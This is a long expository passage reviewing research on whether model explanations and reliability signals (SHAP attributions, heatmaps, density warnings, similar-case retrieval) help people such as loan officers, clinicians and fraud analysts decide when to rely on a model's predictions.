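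This makes sense if people need to learn how far to trust an explanation. An officer who has seen fifty predictions that relied heavily on late payments, and knows how those loans turned out, could find out whether such predictions tend to be wrong, which the officer couldn't learn from the bars alone. Berger and colleagues warn that their result is a correlation, and that none of the 74 papers varied the feedback within an experiment. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a bank, because a loan takes years to succeed or fail and nobody ever learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

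Newer AI hasn't changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (effect size 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But that analysis was exploratory and left out experiments with simple predictive models, so it has little bearing on SHAP bars shown beside a credit score.

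### Skin lesions

A large medical study shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested four displays. One gave the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the prediction (made with GradCAM), a set of similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model.

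In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw twelve photographs, and the model was right about ten of them. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the model to 75.8% with it, but people would have scored 83.3% by following the model every time.

| Display | Overall change | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
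|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the order of the displays is the same in every column. The displays that made people follow the model more when it was right also made them follow it more when it was wrong. The overall results look good only because the model was right five times out of six. If it had been right half the time and people had reacted the same way, every display would have lowered accuracy. The written explanation would have gone from best to worst, and the heatmap would have done about as well as no explanation.

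Most differences between displays are too small to be sure of. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but the written explanation caused significantly more harm than the prediction alone when the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from among hundreds of possibilities. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model raised this by about 21 points. The bare prediction helped most, and Zewe also reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article on the study, that clinicians did best with no explanation. Physicians scored 8.1 points higher with the bare prediction than with the written explanation, but the interval around that gap runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the written explanation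 to a 4.4-point advantage. So the explanations didn't help the physicians, though it isn't clear that they did harm.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Part of the reason may be that the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. However, the researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did, and this supports the expertise explanation.

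### Where heatmaps did help

The best evidence in favour of attributions comes from two experiments on inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. All of them saw a quality score from a model, and about half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

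The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects, so approving everything scores only 50%. Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those without, and were no slower, at about five seconds per board. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone, which scored 95.6%.

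Workers with the heatmap also accepted more of the model's correct predictions (98.6%, up from 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9%, up from 86.4%). An explanation should help people do both. However, the second improvement rests on very few cases. The model's published error rates imply only five wrong predictions in 200 boards, so overruling more of them saved the average worker about half a mistake, while accepting more of the correct predictions saved about ten.

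In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, slightly above the model's 82.2%. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from healthy X-rays. Those with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of these, compared with 68% for those without. This benefits hospitals because each false alarm can send a healthy patient for another scan.

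But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the model's mistakes, compared with 57.7% for those without. Like the untrained participants who judged the skin photographs, they accepted more of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. This again improved results overall because the model was usually right. Of the two inspection experiments, only the one in the factory suggests that a heatmap can help people tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

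Physicians in an earlier study also diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice included a mark on the area that determined the prediction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

In all these tasks, the explanation points to a place, and the person can then see whether the thing is there. A worker who sees only a low score might search a crowded circuit board for five seconds, find nothing and approve it. With a heatmap, the same worker looks at one corner and sees the empty socket. Attributions can be defended as a guide to where to look, and that defence works here because looking takes almost no effort.

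Guessing ages is different because a heatmap that highlights the wrinkles around someone's eyes directs attention to a sensible place but doesn't show whether the person is 43 or 51. The skin photographs fall in between. A heatmap can direct an untrained person to the edge of a mole, but they may not know what a dangerous edge looks like.

Loan applications seem closer to the age task. The officer can check whether the late payments happened, but if they did, the officer still can't tell from the +8 whether this applicant will default. Checking also takes a phone call or a records search, while the factory worker needed only a glance.

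The factory workers also had more than an attribution. According to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, both groups saw a picture of a faultless product beside each board, as is normal at Siemens. The heatmap was an anomaly map, which marks where a board departs from a faultless one, so unlike SHAP or LIME it already compares the present case with what is normal. The best result for attributions alone therefore comes from a display that wasn't quite an attribution and was shown with a reference picture.

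When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps still added 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens staff. The reference picture may also explain why expertise mattered so little, since comparing one corner of a circuit board with a good example probably doesn't take years of experience.

### Would more accurate attributions help?

If faulty explanations are the problem, better methods should solve it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling exactly how correct the explanations were. The 200 participants looked at wiggly curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve had one bump that determined its class, upwards for A and downwards for B, along with random bumps of about the same size that made the right one hard to find without help.

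One group saw a heatmap that covered the bump exactly. The other groups saw it shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the bump. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Baer and colleagues used a made-up rule instead of a real AI, so they could be certain what a correct explanation was.

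| Overlap with the true bump | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmap correctness clearly matters, because people with the two worst heatmaps did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because people were already close to chance at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness is inconclusive, and the true difference in people's performance could be anything from zero to about 15 points. A developer who improves an attribution method from fairly accurate to perfect therefore can't count on users noticing.

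The top row is more discouraging. Most participants couldn't say what the rule was, even though it fits in one sentence and they had a perfect explanation and practice with feedback. The 69% average combines two groups, one that caught on and did very well and another that stayed near chance. Some participants predicted well while describing the wrong pattern.

The experiment measured how well participants understood the AI, not how well they made decisions. The AI was never wrong, so participants had no errors to catch. The experiment also doesn't show what 85% correctness would mean for a set of SHAP values, which have no position to shift sideways. But it does separate two easily confused complaints. One is that the explanation isn't faithful enough, which a more faithful explanation fixes. The other is that people may not know what to do with a faithful explanation, and for that they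 need something besides accuracy.

### What people ask for

In 2022 workshops on the fairness of loan decisions, participants wanted to know how many similar applications there had been and what their outcomes were. Their request resembles the density and local fit criteria, although they were thinking about fairness, not statistical reliability.

In a list of similar applications, "outcome" can mean the bank's decision or whether the applicant repaid. A refused applicant would want to see the decisions, which show whether the bank treats like cases alike. The officer needs the repayment records to check whether the model's predictions came true. If the bank consistently refused every applicant with a debt of 60 and three late payments, a list of past decisions would make the model look dependable, even if most of those applicants would have repaid.

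Lay users in a 2023 study also understood SHAP explanations less well when the case was near the decision boundary, the line between one classification and the other. The loan model shows how this can happen. An applicant with a debt of 60, one late payment and five years in the job has a predicted risk of 31, just above the bank's limit of 30. The SHAP values are +10 for debt, 0 for late payments and +1 for years in the job. Debt is by far the largest contribution, but one more year in the job would remove the +1, bring the risk down to 30 and get the applicant a loan. A counterfactual example would show this directly, while the SHAP bars don't show where the limit is.

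People may want information that doesn't improve their decisions, and their opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations help. Chu and colleagues asked participants to rate how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. The real maps scored 5.37 out of 7, and the random blobs scored 4.71, still above the middle of the scale. In the experiment with the curves, people's ratings tracked their performance only when the heatmap was fully correct. The ratings were therefore no guide to performance among people with misleading explanations, who most need to notice that something is wrong.

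Confidence is no better. The physicians in the skin study became significantly more confident with heatmaps and with written explanations, but not with the bare prediction, which had helped them most. (In fairness to the written explanations, they also brought physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy.)

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations and other changes to the display or procedure meant to improve this helped in seven of the studies, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six. Raees and Papangelis argue that asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they rely on it at the right times. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so there is even less evidence about people like the loan officer.

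The workshop participants asked for something that the bars can't provide, so their request is more promising than a request for clearer bars. But it could fail in the same way as the written explanations did. Suppose the officer reads that 270 of 300 similar borrowers repaid. That number may be useful, or it may just reassure the officer enough to stop looking for the clerical error. Researchers could distinguish these effects in an experiment only if the model were wrong often enough for its errors to affect the results. With two wrong predictions out of twelve, as in the skin study, almost anything that makes people agree with the model will seem to improve their decisions.

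## How can a user be told whether a case resembles the training data, and do people act on it?

The workshop participants wanted to know how many similar applications there had been. To answer them, a bank has to define "similar", and different definitions can give very different counts for the same applicant.

Schulam and Saria took their two criteria, density (similar cases in the training data) and local fit (small errors on those cases), from a 1992 paper by Leonard, Kramer and Ungar on neural networks that compute their own reliability. A prediction can meet one criterion and fail the other. Bank A's training data includes 300 similar borrowers, so a prediction for the next one easily meets the density criterion, but it fails on local fit if the model was badly wrong about half of those 300.

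### Scoring a prediction after training

Schulam and Saria's method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates how much a prediction would have changed if the model had been trained on slightly different data. The classic way to estimate this is the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 borrowers at random from the bank's 1,000, allowing repeats, trains a new model on them, and repeats the process many times. At Bank A, nearly every draw contains between 270 and 330 borrowers like the applicant, so the new models learn from similar evidence. Bank B has only two such borrowers, and about one draw in seven contains neither. A flexible model trained on that draw has no similar borrowers to learn from, so Bank B's predictions for the applicant will vary more from draw to draw.

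Training hundreds of models is expensive. RUE replaces each retraining with a single correction to the finished model's parameters:

$$\theta^*\approx\hat\theta-H^{-1}L\,(w-\mathbf{1})$$

Here θ̂ is the finished model's parameters and w counts how often each training case came up in the draw. L records how each case's error changes as the parameters move, and H is the curvature of the total training error, which is high where the data pin the parameters down. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predictions from the corrected models. For large training sets, its square is approximately

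$$\sum_i r_i^2\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x_i)=\bigl[\nabla f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f(x_i)\bigr]^2$$

where r is the model's error on training case i, and k measures how strongly that case affects the prediction for the new case x. Large errors on influential cases raise the score, which is the local fit criterion. Density comes in through H, because plentiful data make H large and its inverse small. The model itself therefore determines what counts as similar. Two applicants are alike if the same parameters drive their predictions, even if their features look quite different.

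Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard data sets, including house prices, the strength of concrete and the quality of red wine. They trained a small neural network on each and checked whether its worst predictions had the highest uncertainty scores. RUE beat three other methods on most of the data sets. One of those methods estimated how densely the training cases surround the new one, without using any information about errors. But the results varied a lot. On data from a power plant, no method gave a wrong prediction a higher uncertainty score than a right one more than 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

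These tests probably understate how much density matters, because the researchers split each data set at random, so the test cases resembled the training cases. RUE also takes a lot of computation for large networks. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, and Schulam and Saria left the necessary shortcuts to future work. The loan officer also can't tell from a single score whether the bank has seen few such applicants or has often been wrong about them.

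### From percentiles to densities

The simplest way to show density is to give the percentile of each feature. Suppose a bank's applicants average 42 years of age and 20 years of work experience. Both features have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Two applicants are both 60 years old, but one has worked for 38 years and the other for two.

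| Applicant | Percentile for age | Percentile for experience | Ordinary distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, 38 years of work | 93 | 93 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Aged 60, 2 years of work | 93 | 7 | 2.1 | 6.7 |

Both applicants are 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each feature, so their percentiles look equally unremarkable. Yet the bank's data include many 60-year-olds with long careers and hardly any who have just started work. Percentiles don't show this difference because each one describes a single feature. They can also make ordinary applicants look unusual. With 20 unrelated features, 64% of ordinary applicants will be in the top or bottom 2.5% on at least one.

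Another approach is to measure the distance to the k nearest training cases, where k might be 10. This accounts for combinations of features, but the result depends on k. At Bank B, the two nearest borrowers match the applicant from the loan example exactly, so with k = 2 the distance is zero, just as at Bank A. With k = 10, the other eight are further away, and the difference between the banks appears. The result also depends on how the features are scaled. Without adjustment, three percentage points of debt count as much as three late payments, although in the loan formula the debt adds 1.5 points of risk and the late payments add 12. Developers often divide each feature by its standard deviation, which puts the features on a common scale but ignores how much each one matters to the prediction.

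The Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlation by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ contains the averages and Σ the variances and covariances of the features. For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, this becomes

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

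The applicant with the long career is at a distance of √(0.45/0.19), or about 1.5, and the one who has just started work is at √(8.55/0.19), or about 6.7. If the data followed a two-dimensional bell curve, 31% of applicants would be further out than the first and about one in six billion further out than the second. Real data have more odd cases, since some people raise children or move countries before they take a paid job, so a bank should compare an applicant's distance with those of its past applicants instead of relying on the bell curve.

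Mahalanobis distance has a blind spot of its own, because it uses only averages, variances and correlations. If half the bank's borrowers had a debt of 20 and the other half a debt of 60, an applicant with a debt of 40 would be at distance zero, the most typical value possible, though the bank had never lent to anyone like that. A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump over every training case and adding up their heights at the new case:

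$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x-x_i)$$

K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The estimate is close to zero in the gap between 20 and 60 unless the bumps are wide enough to fill it. If they are too narrow, only near-copies of past applicants count as familiar. Schulam and Saria chose the width by testing how well the estimate at each candidate width predicted where held-out training cases would fall.

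### When there are many features

All distances become less informative as features are added. Among 1,000 training cases described by two unrelated, bell-shaped features with a standard deviation of 1, two random cases are typically 1.8 apart, while a typical case has a neighbour less than 0.1 away. With 100 such features, random cases are about 14 apart and the nearest neighbour is still about 11 away, so even the closest training case is not very similar.

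A single unusual value can also go undetected when there are many normal ones. Suppose the bank flags the 5% of applicants with the largest Mahalanobis distances, and an applicant is five standard deviations from the average on one feature but ordinary on the rest. With two features, the applicant's distance is about 5.1 and the limit is 2.4, so the bank flags the applicant. With 100 features, the distance is about 11.14 and the limit is 11.15, so it doesn't. The bank would also have to estimate 4,950 correlations for 100 features, and it couldn't compute the distance at all with fewer past cases than features.

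One remedy is to measure similarity by counting only the differences that affect the model's predictions, as RUE does. Two photographs of the same mole can differ in almost every pixel, so for images developers often compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs. Another remedy is to check only the most important features.

*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy, 2024) describes an Australian Bureau of Meteorology model that corrects temperature and humidity forecasts at 11 sites. The Bureau used SHAP to understand the model and added checks based on both of Schulam and Saria's criteria. The density check flags a forecast when the value of its most important feature is outside the range of the training data. It flagged only about 0.5% of the forecasts,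 but their errors were larger than average at almost all sites and in one case twice as large. The other density measures the Bureau tried did no better.

### Where to draw the line

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a distance from the training data into a warning. If the bank sets it to flag the most unusual 10% of its past applicants, it will flag about 10% of new ones even if the mix of applicants hasn't changed.

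For the officer with 200 files and time to check 20, suppose the model's yes-or-no advice is wrong for 40% of the 20 most unusual applicants and 20% of the other 180. If a density warning flags the 20 unusual files, the officer who checks them will review eight errors, compared with about four in 20 files picked at random. The other 36 errors will still be missed. Reversing the advice on every flagged file would correct the eight errors but introduce 12 new ones, so a warning with these error rates is a reason to examine a file more closely, not to reverse the model's advice automatically.

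A rare case can be easy to predict because its unusual feature is unrelated to the outcome, or because the pattern in the training data continues beyond the range of that data. The case may also be so extreme that even a bad estimate leads to the right decision. For example, the bank's formula predicts a 150% default risk for an applicant with a debt of 300, one late payment and six years in the job. A risk can't exceed 100%, but refusing the loan is probably still right.

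Han and colleagues chose their thresholds by trial and error. Their density check and two checks based on past errors together flagged 5% to 10% of forecasts. The typical error of the flagged forecasts was 1.1 to 1.5 times the site's average. The checks missed some large errors and raised some false alarms. A customer who saw a flag didn't necessarily have a better forecast to use. On one January day, the model's minimum temperature forecast was flagged but was closer to the actual temperature than the uncorrected forecast it started from.

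### Prediction intervals and unfamiliar cases

Many models come with a measure of uncertainty, such as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) argue in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* that such ranges fail where training data are sparse. Conformal prediction, a popular way to compute them, measures the model's errors on past cases it wasn't trained on and makes the ranges wide enough to contain the true value for 90% of such cases. This guarantee holds on average over all cases, so among 1,000 applicants, the ranges could be wrong for all 20 unusual ones and still be right for 900 of the others, which meets the 90% guarantee.

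Textbook intervals for linear models do widen with distance, but not by much. Their width is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{D^2}{n-1}}$$

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and n the number of training cases. With 1,000 cases, the interval for the 60-year-old who has just started work is only 2% wider than for the one with the long career. Most of its width comes from the ordinary scatter of outcomes around the line, and the formula takes for granted that the line continues. RUE leaves out that scatter. For a linear model with errors of similar size everywhere, the square of its score is proportional to 1/n + D²/(n−1), which is 14 times as large for the applicant who has just started work. So Shahbazi and Asudeh have a point about intervals, although some other uncertainty scores do respond to unfamiliar cases.

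Their own measures use only the data. For each new case, they take its k nearest training cases and estimate two probabilities. One reflects how poorly the data represent the case, based on how far away those neighbours are, and the other reflects how much the neighbours' outcomes disagree. A judge deciding on bail could then see which problem a warning refers to and cite it as a reason to set aside the model's prediction. In their experiments on several kinds of data and model, the models consistently performed worse where the measures indicated high distrust.

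Shahbazi and Asudeh consider it an advantage that the measures don't depend on the model, since a bank could publish them with the data set. Schulam and Saria wanted a definition of similarity that comes from the model. The loan officer has a reason to prefer that approach, because models fail differently on unfamiliar cases. A linear model's predictions keep rising or falling at the same rate beyond the training data, while those of a model made of decision trees level off. But RUE assumes that the model's form is right, so if a linear model is fitted to a curved relationship, RUE can't warn of the error where there are no data to reveal it. The simpler count of neighbours doesn't depend on that assumption.

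### Whether the attribution gives the unfamiliar case away

With tree models, the attribution for an unusual applicant may look completely normal. Trees learn by splitting the training data at certain values, so if the highest debt in the data was 80, no split lies above 80. The trees therefore treat an applicant with a debt of 150 the same as an otherwise identical applicant with a debt of 80, and the copying version of SHAP produces identical bars for both. Han and colleagues saw this in their weather model. When the humidity near Brisbane fell below anything in the nine weeks of training data, the SHAP value of the main feature stopped changing with it, and the forecast was far too high.

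Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, looked for the same problem in image models. They computed attribution maps for small pictures of clothing, using a network trained on such pictures and networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits or birds and dogs, for which a shirt is a completely foreign input. The maps often looked alike. With one method, the maps from the clothing network and from a network trained on general photographs had a visual similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, although the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.03. SHAP maps had a lower visual similarity, between 0.38 and 0.72, and their pixel rankings were also almost unrelated. A computer could detect the difference by comparing the two maps, but a user has no normal map to compare with.

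Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale. When the dogs belonged to breeds the model had never been trained on, the testers rejected it because the predicted breeds were wrong. They hardly used the maps. The researchers point out that this may be specific to dogs, which people can recognise for themselves. The result may not apply to lending, for example, because a loan officer can't see that a predicted risk of 42% is wrong.

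### What people do without a warning

Banks and hospitals can't avoid cases unlike the training data. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes such cases as common in practice, citing work by Liu and colleagues and by Chiang and Yin. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* is about people's reliance on models when the data shift.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) deliberately included cases that differed from the model's training data. In two tasks, crowd workers predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend. The model had learned only from defendants older than about 25, but half of the test cases were younger. In a third task, people guessed someone's profession from a biography, and the model had learned only from the longer biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, and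 nobody told them which cases were unfamiliar to the model.

| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, as the density criterion predicts. Liu and colleagues chose the dividing lines between familiar and unfamiliar cases to make this drop as large as possible. But the model still got more than three-quarters of the unfamiliar biographies right.

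Shahbazi and Asudeh advise users to discard a prediction, or at least not rely on it, when distrust is high and the decision is critical. Following this advice would hardly have helped these participants, because on unfamiliar cases, people working alone were about as accurate as the model in the two crime tasks and clearly less accurate in the biography task. The advice makes more sense for judges or loan officers who know something the model doesn't, but the experiment included no such experts.

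In the crime tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on defendants unlike those in the training data. The same drop occurred among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so at least part of it must have a cause other than people noticing that the model was less reliable on these cases. For example, the model's rules for older defendants may depart further from common sense when applied to young ones. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw the predictions showed no significant drop.

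These three groups also saw which features counted for or against each prediction, and some participants could change the features and see how the prediction changed. This interactive version made people in the crime tasks more likely to call the help useful, but it didn't make them more accurate or better at rejecting wrong predictions, whether the cases were familiar or unfamiliar.

### What a warning changes

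*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that a warning can help. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

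The test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overprices it because it ignores that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who didn't. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula made people better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow the model more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

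A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model, and showing the formula no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula took up their attention.

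The fourth experiment tested such a warning with 800 people. For two apartments with an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed this out and asked them to take it into account. People who got the message moved their estimates further from the model's inflated price, whether or not they saw the formula. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

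This is good evidence that people can act on information about density, and that they may need it most when the screen already shows many details about the model. SHAP bars are not a formula, but they also give the officer more numbers to read, so they could distract in the same way. However, the experiment tested warnings under easier conditions than a bank's, because the researchers picked the apartments by hand and showed the message only where the model was badly wrong. A real density check would also flag applicants about whom the model was right, like 12 of the officer's 20 files, and people might learn to ignore the warnings or start to override good predictions.

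In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues hypothesise that people adjust a model's predictions by amounts that are too similar for usual and unusual cases. Suppose a model's prices are typically $20,000 too high for ordinary apartments and $200,000 too high for strange ones. Someone who always subtracts $100,000 makes the ordinary estimates worse and corrects only half the error on the strange ones. If the hypothesis is right, telling people that a case is ordinary could be as useful as telling them that it isn't. The planned tests in the apartment experiment covered only the strange apartments, so they don't show whether people trusted the model more on ordinary apartments because they saw no warning.

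The wording probably matters too. The red message named the bedrooms and bathrooms, and most people know enough about apartments to see why that combination would mislead a formula. "Mahalanobis distance 6.7" wouldn't show a loan officer what was unusual about an applicant. But a bank could use the same averages and correlations to produce a more helpful message, such as "Applicants aged 60 have about 36 years of work experience on average, and this one has two." The officer would then at least know what to ask about.

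## How does the model behave on similar cases, and does showing this help?

A density warning alerts the loan officer when the bank has seen few applicants like the current one. If the bank has seen many, the officer can apply the local fit criterion and ask how well the model did on them. To find out, the bank chooses a measure of similarity, retrieves the past applicants closest to the new one, and compares the model's predictions for them with the actual outcomes.

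### Checking the model's record

Suppose the software finds the 20 past borrowers most similar to the applicant whose predicted risk is 42%. The model's predictions for these 20 averaged 41%, or about eight defaults, but 15 of them (75%) defaulted.

Twenty people are a small sample, so the officer also needs to know how much of the gap could be chance. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. If a share p̂ of k neighbours defaulted, it runs between

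$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2k}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{k}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 15 defaults among 20 borrowers, the interval is about 53% to 89%. The model's 41% is well below that, so the model looks too optimistic about applicants like this one. If each of the 20 had really had a 41% risk, 15 or more defaults would occur only about twice in a thousand tries.

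This finding wouldn't change the decision, because the bank refuses anyone above 30. But if only two of the 20 had defaulted, the interval would run from 3% to 30%, and the officer would have good reason to reconsider the refusal. The attribution would be the same in both cases (+10, +8 and +4).

The bank knows outcomes only for the loans it granted. Since it normally refuses people with a predicted risk of 41%, the 20 borrowers must be exceptions or date from before the limit. If officers made exceptions for people who seemed unusually reliable, the 75% could understate the risk for ordinary applicants with the same figures. The officer should also expect false alarms. A 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in twenty, so around ten of every 200 files would show a gap like this even if the model were perfect.

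The result also depends on k, the number of neighbours. If the officer looked at the five nearest borrowers and four had defaulted, the interval would be 38% to 96%, which includes the model's prediction. With 200 neighbours, there might be 84 defaults, or 42%, against an average prediction of 40%. The model would look accurate because its errors on the nearest 20 would be averaged with the results for 180 less similar borrowers. Anyone who can change k after seeing the results can pick the answer they like, so the bank should choose k in advance, using the value that best revealed the model's errors on past cases.

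The comparison is only fair for borrowers the model didn't train on. A decision tree with unlimited levels can reproduce every outcome it was trained on, so it would look perfect on the 20 neighbours even if it did badly on new applicants. The bank could set aside a fifth of its records before training, but then only about 60 of Bank A's 300 similar borrowers would be available for the check. Or it could divide the records into five parts and predict the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the other four. Every borrower would then have a fair prediction, but it would come from one of five models that differ slightly from the one in use.

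### What counts as similar

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a system for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, who review transactions that a model has flagged as possible fraud. An earlier experiment by the same group had suggested that SHAP explanations alone didn't help experts make better decisions. The new system retrieves the most similar past transactions and draws them as dots around the flagged one. More similar transactions are closer together, and each dot's colour shows whether the transaction turned out to be fraud.

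The obvious way to measure similarity is to compare raw features, but this ignores the model. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that first asks whether the amount is above $10,000. Transactions of $9,900 and $10,100 may be identical in every other way, yet they go down different branches, so the model's record on one may be a poor guide to the other. The researchers therefore also compared attributions. By this measure, two transactions are alike if each feature pushed the prediction up or down by about the same amount in both. Both measures fit the formula

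$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(z_{aj}-z_{bj})^2}$$

where z stands for either the feature values or the SHAP values, and all the weights w are 1. Two further versions compare feature values but give more weight to features with large SHAP values, either on average or for the present case.

In the loan model, comparing applicants by their SHAP values solves the problem of scale, because each difference is weighted by how much it changes the predicted risk. But a tree model can give the same SHAP values for a debt of 150 as for one of 80, so a very unusual applicant could seem to have many close neighbours.

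SHAP similarity also leaves out any feature the model doesn't use. Suppose seasonal workers default more often than others, but the model doesn't use job type. The 20 nearest borrowers by SHAP values would include both seasonal and permanent workers, and the model might look right on average. A comparison of raw features that included job type would pick out the seasonal workers and reveal the error. To catch this kind of error, a bank needs at least one measure of similarity that doesn't come from the model.

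To find similar images, developers compare embeddings, which also come from the model. If a network has learned to ignore a detail, two images that differ only in that detail will be close neighbours, even if a doctor would consider the detail decisive.

To test the four measures, Weerts and colleagues simulated the analysts. A simulated analyst's confidence that an alert is real fraud equals the share of fraud among the neighbours, with more weight on closer ones:

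$$c=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Here y is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance to the current case. For example, if three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4 and only the nearest was fraud, the confidence is 57%, whereas a plain average would give 33%.

The researchers ranked the alerts by this number and by the model's own confidence, and checked which ranking put more of the true positives near the top. The neighbour-based ranking mostly did better on Rabobank's fraud data and on two of three public data sets. On the third, it did better only for a narrow range of k. SHAP similarity gave the best results on all but one data set. On the fraud data, the neighbour-based ranking typically needed about 20 neighbours to do better than the model's confidence, so showing only the most similar case may not be enough.

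The outcomes of similar cases therefore provide information that the model's confidence doesn't. But a simulated analyst who only averages these outcomes could be replaced by code that corrects the model's score. Showing real analysts the similar cases is useful if they notice things the average misses, such as that the cases belong to an old fraud scheme. Only four analysts tried the system. They rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but the study didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

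### Combining neighbours with attributions

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, use attributions to choose which examples to show. Their method first runs LIME on 1,000 training images of each class to find the regions that matter to the model. It keeps the regions that recur and discards those that add little to the model's confidence across the class. It also builds a prototype of each class by taking the median value of every pixel. Finally, it ranks the training images of the predicted class by their difference from the prototype within the important regions:

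$$L=\rho\sum_{i}\lVert M_i\odot(N-P)\rVert^2$$

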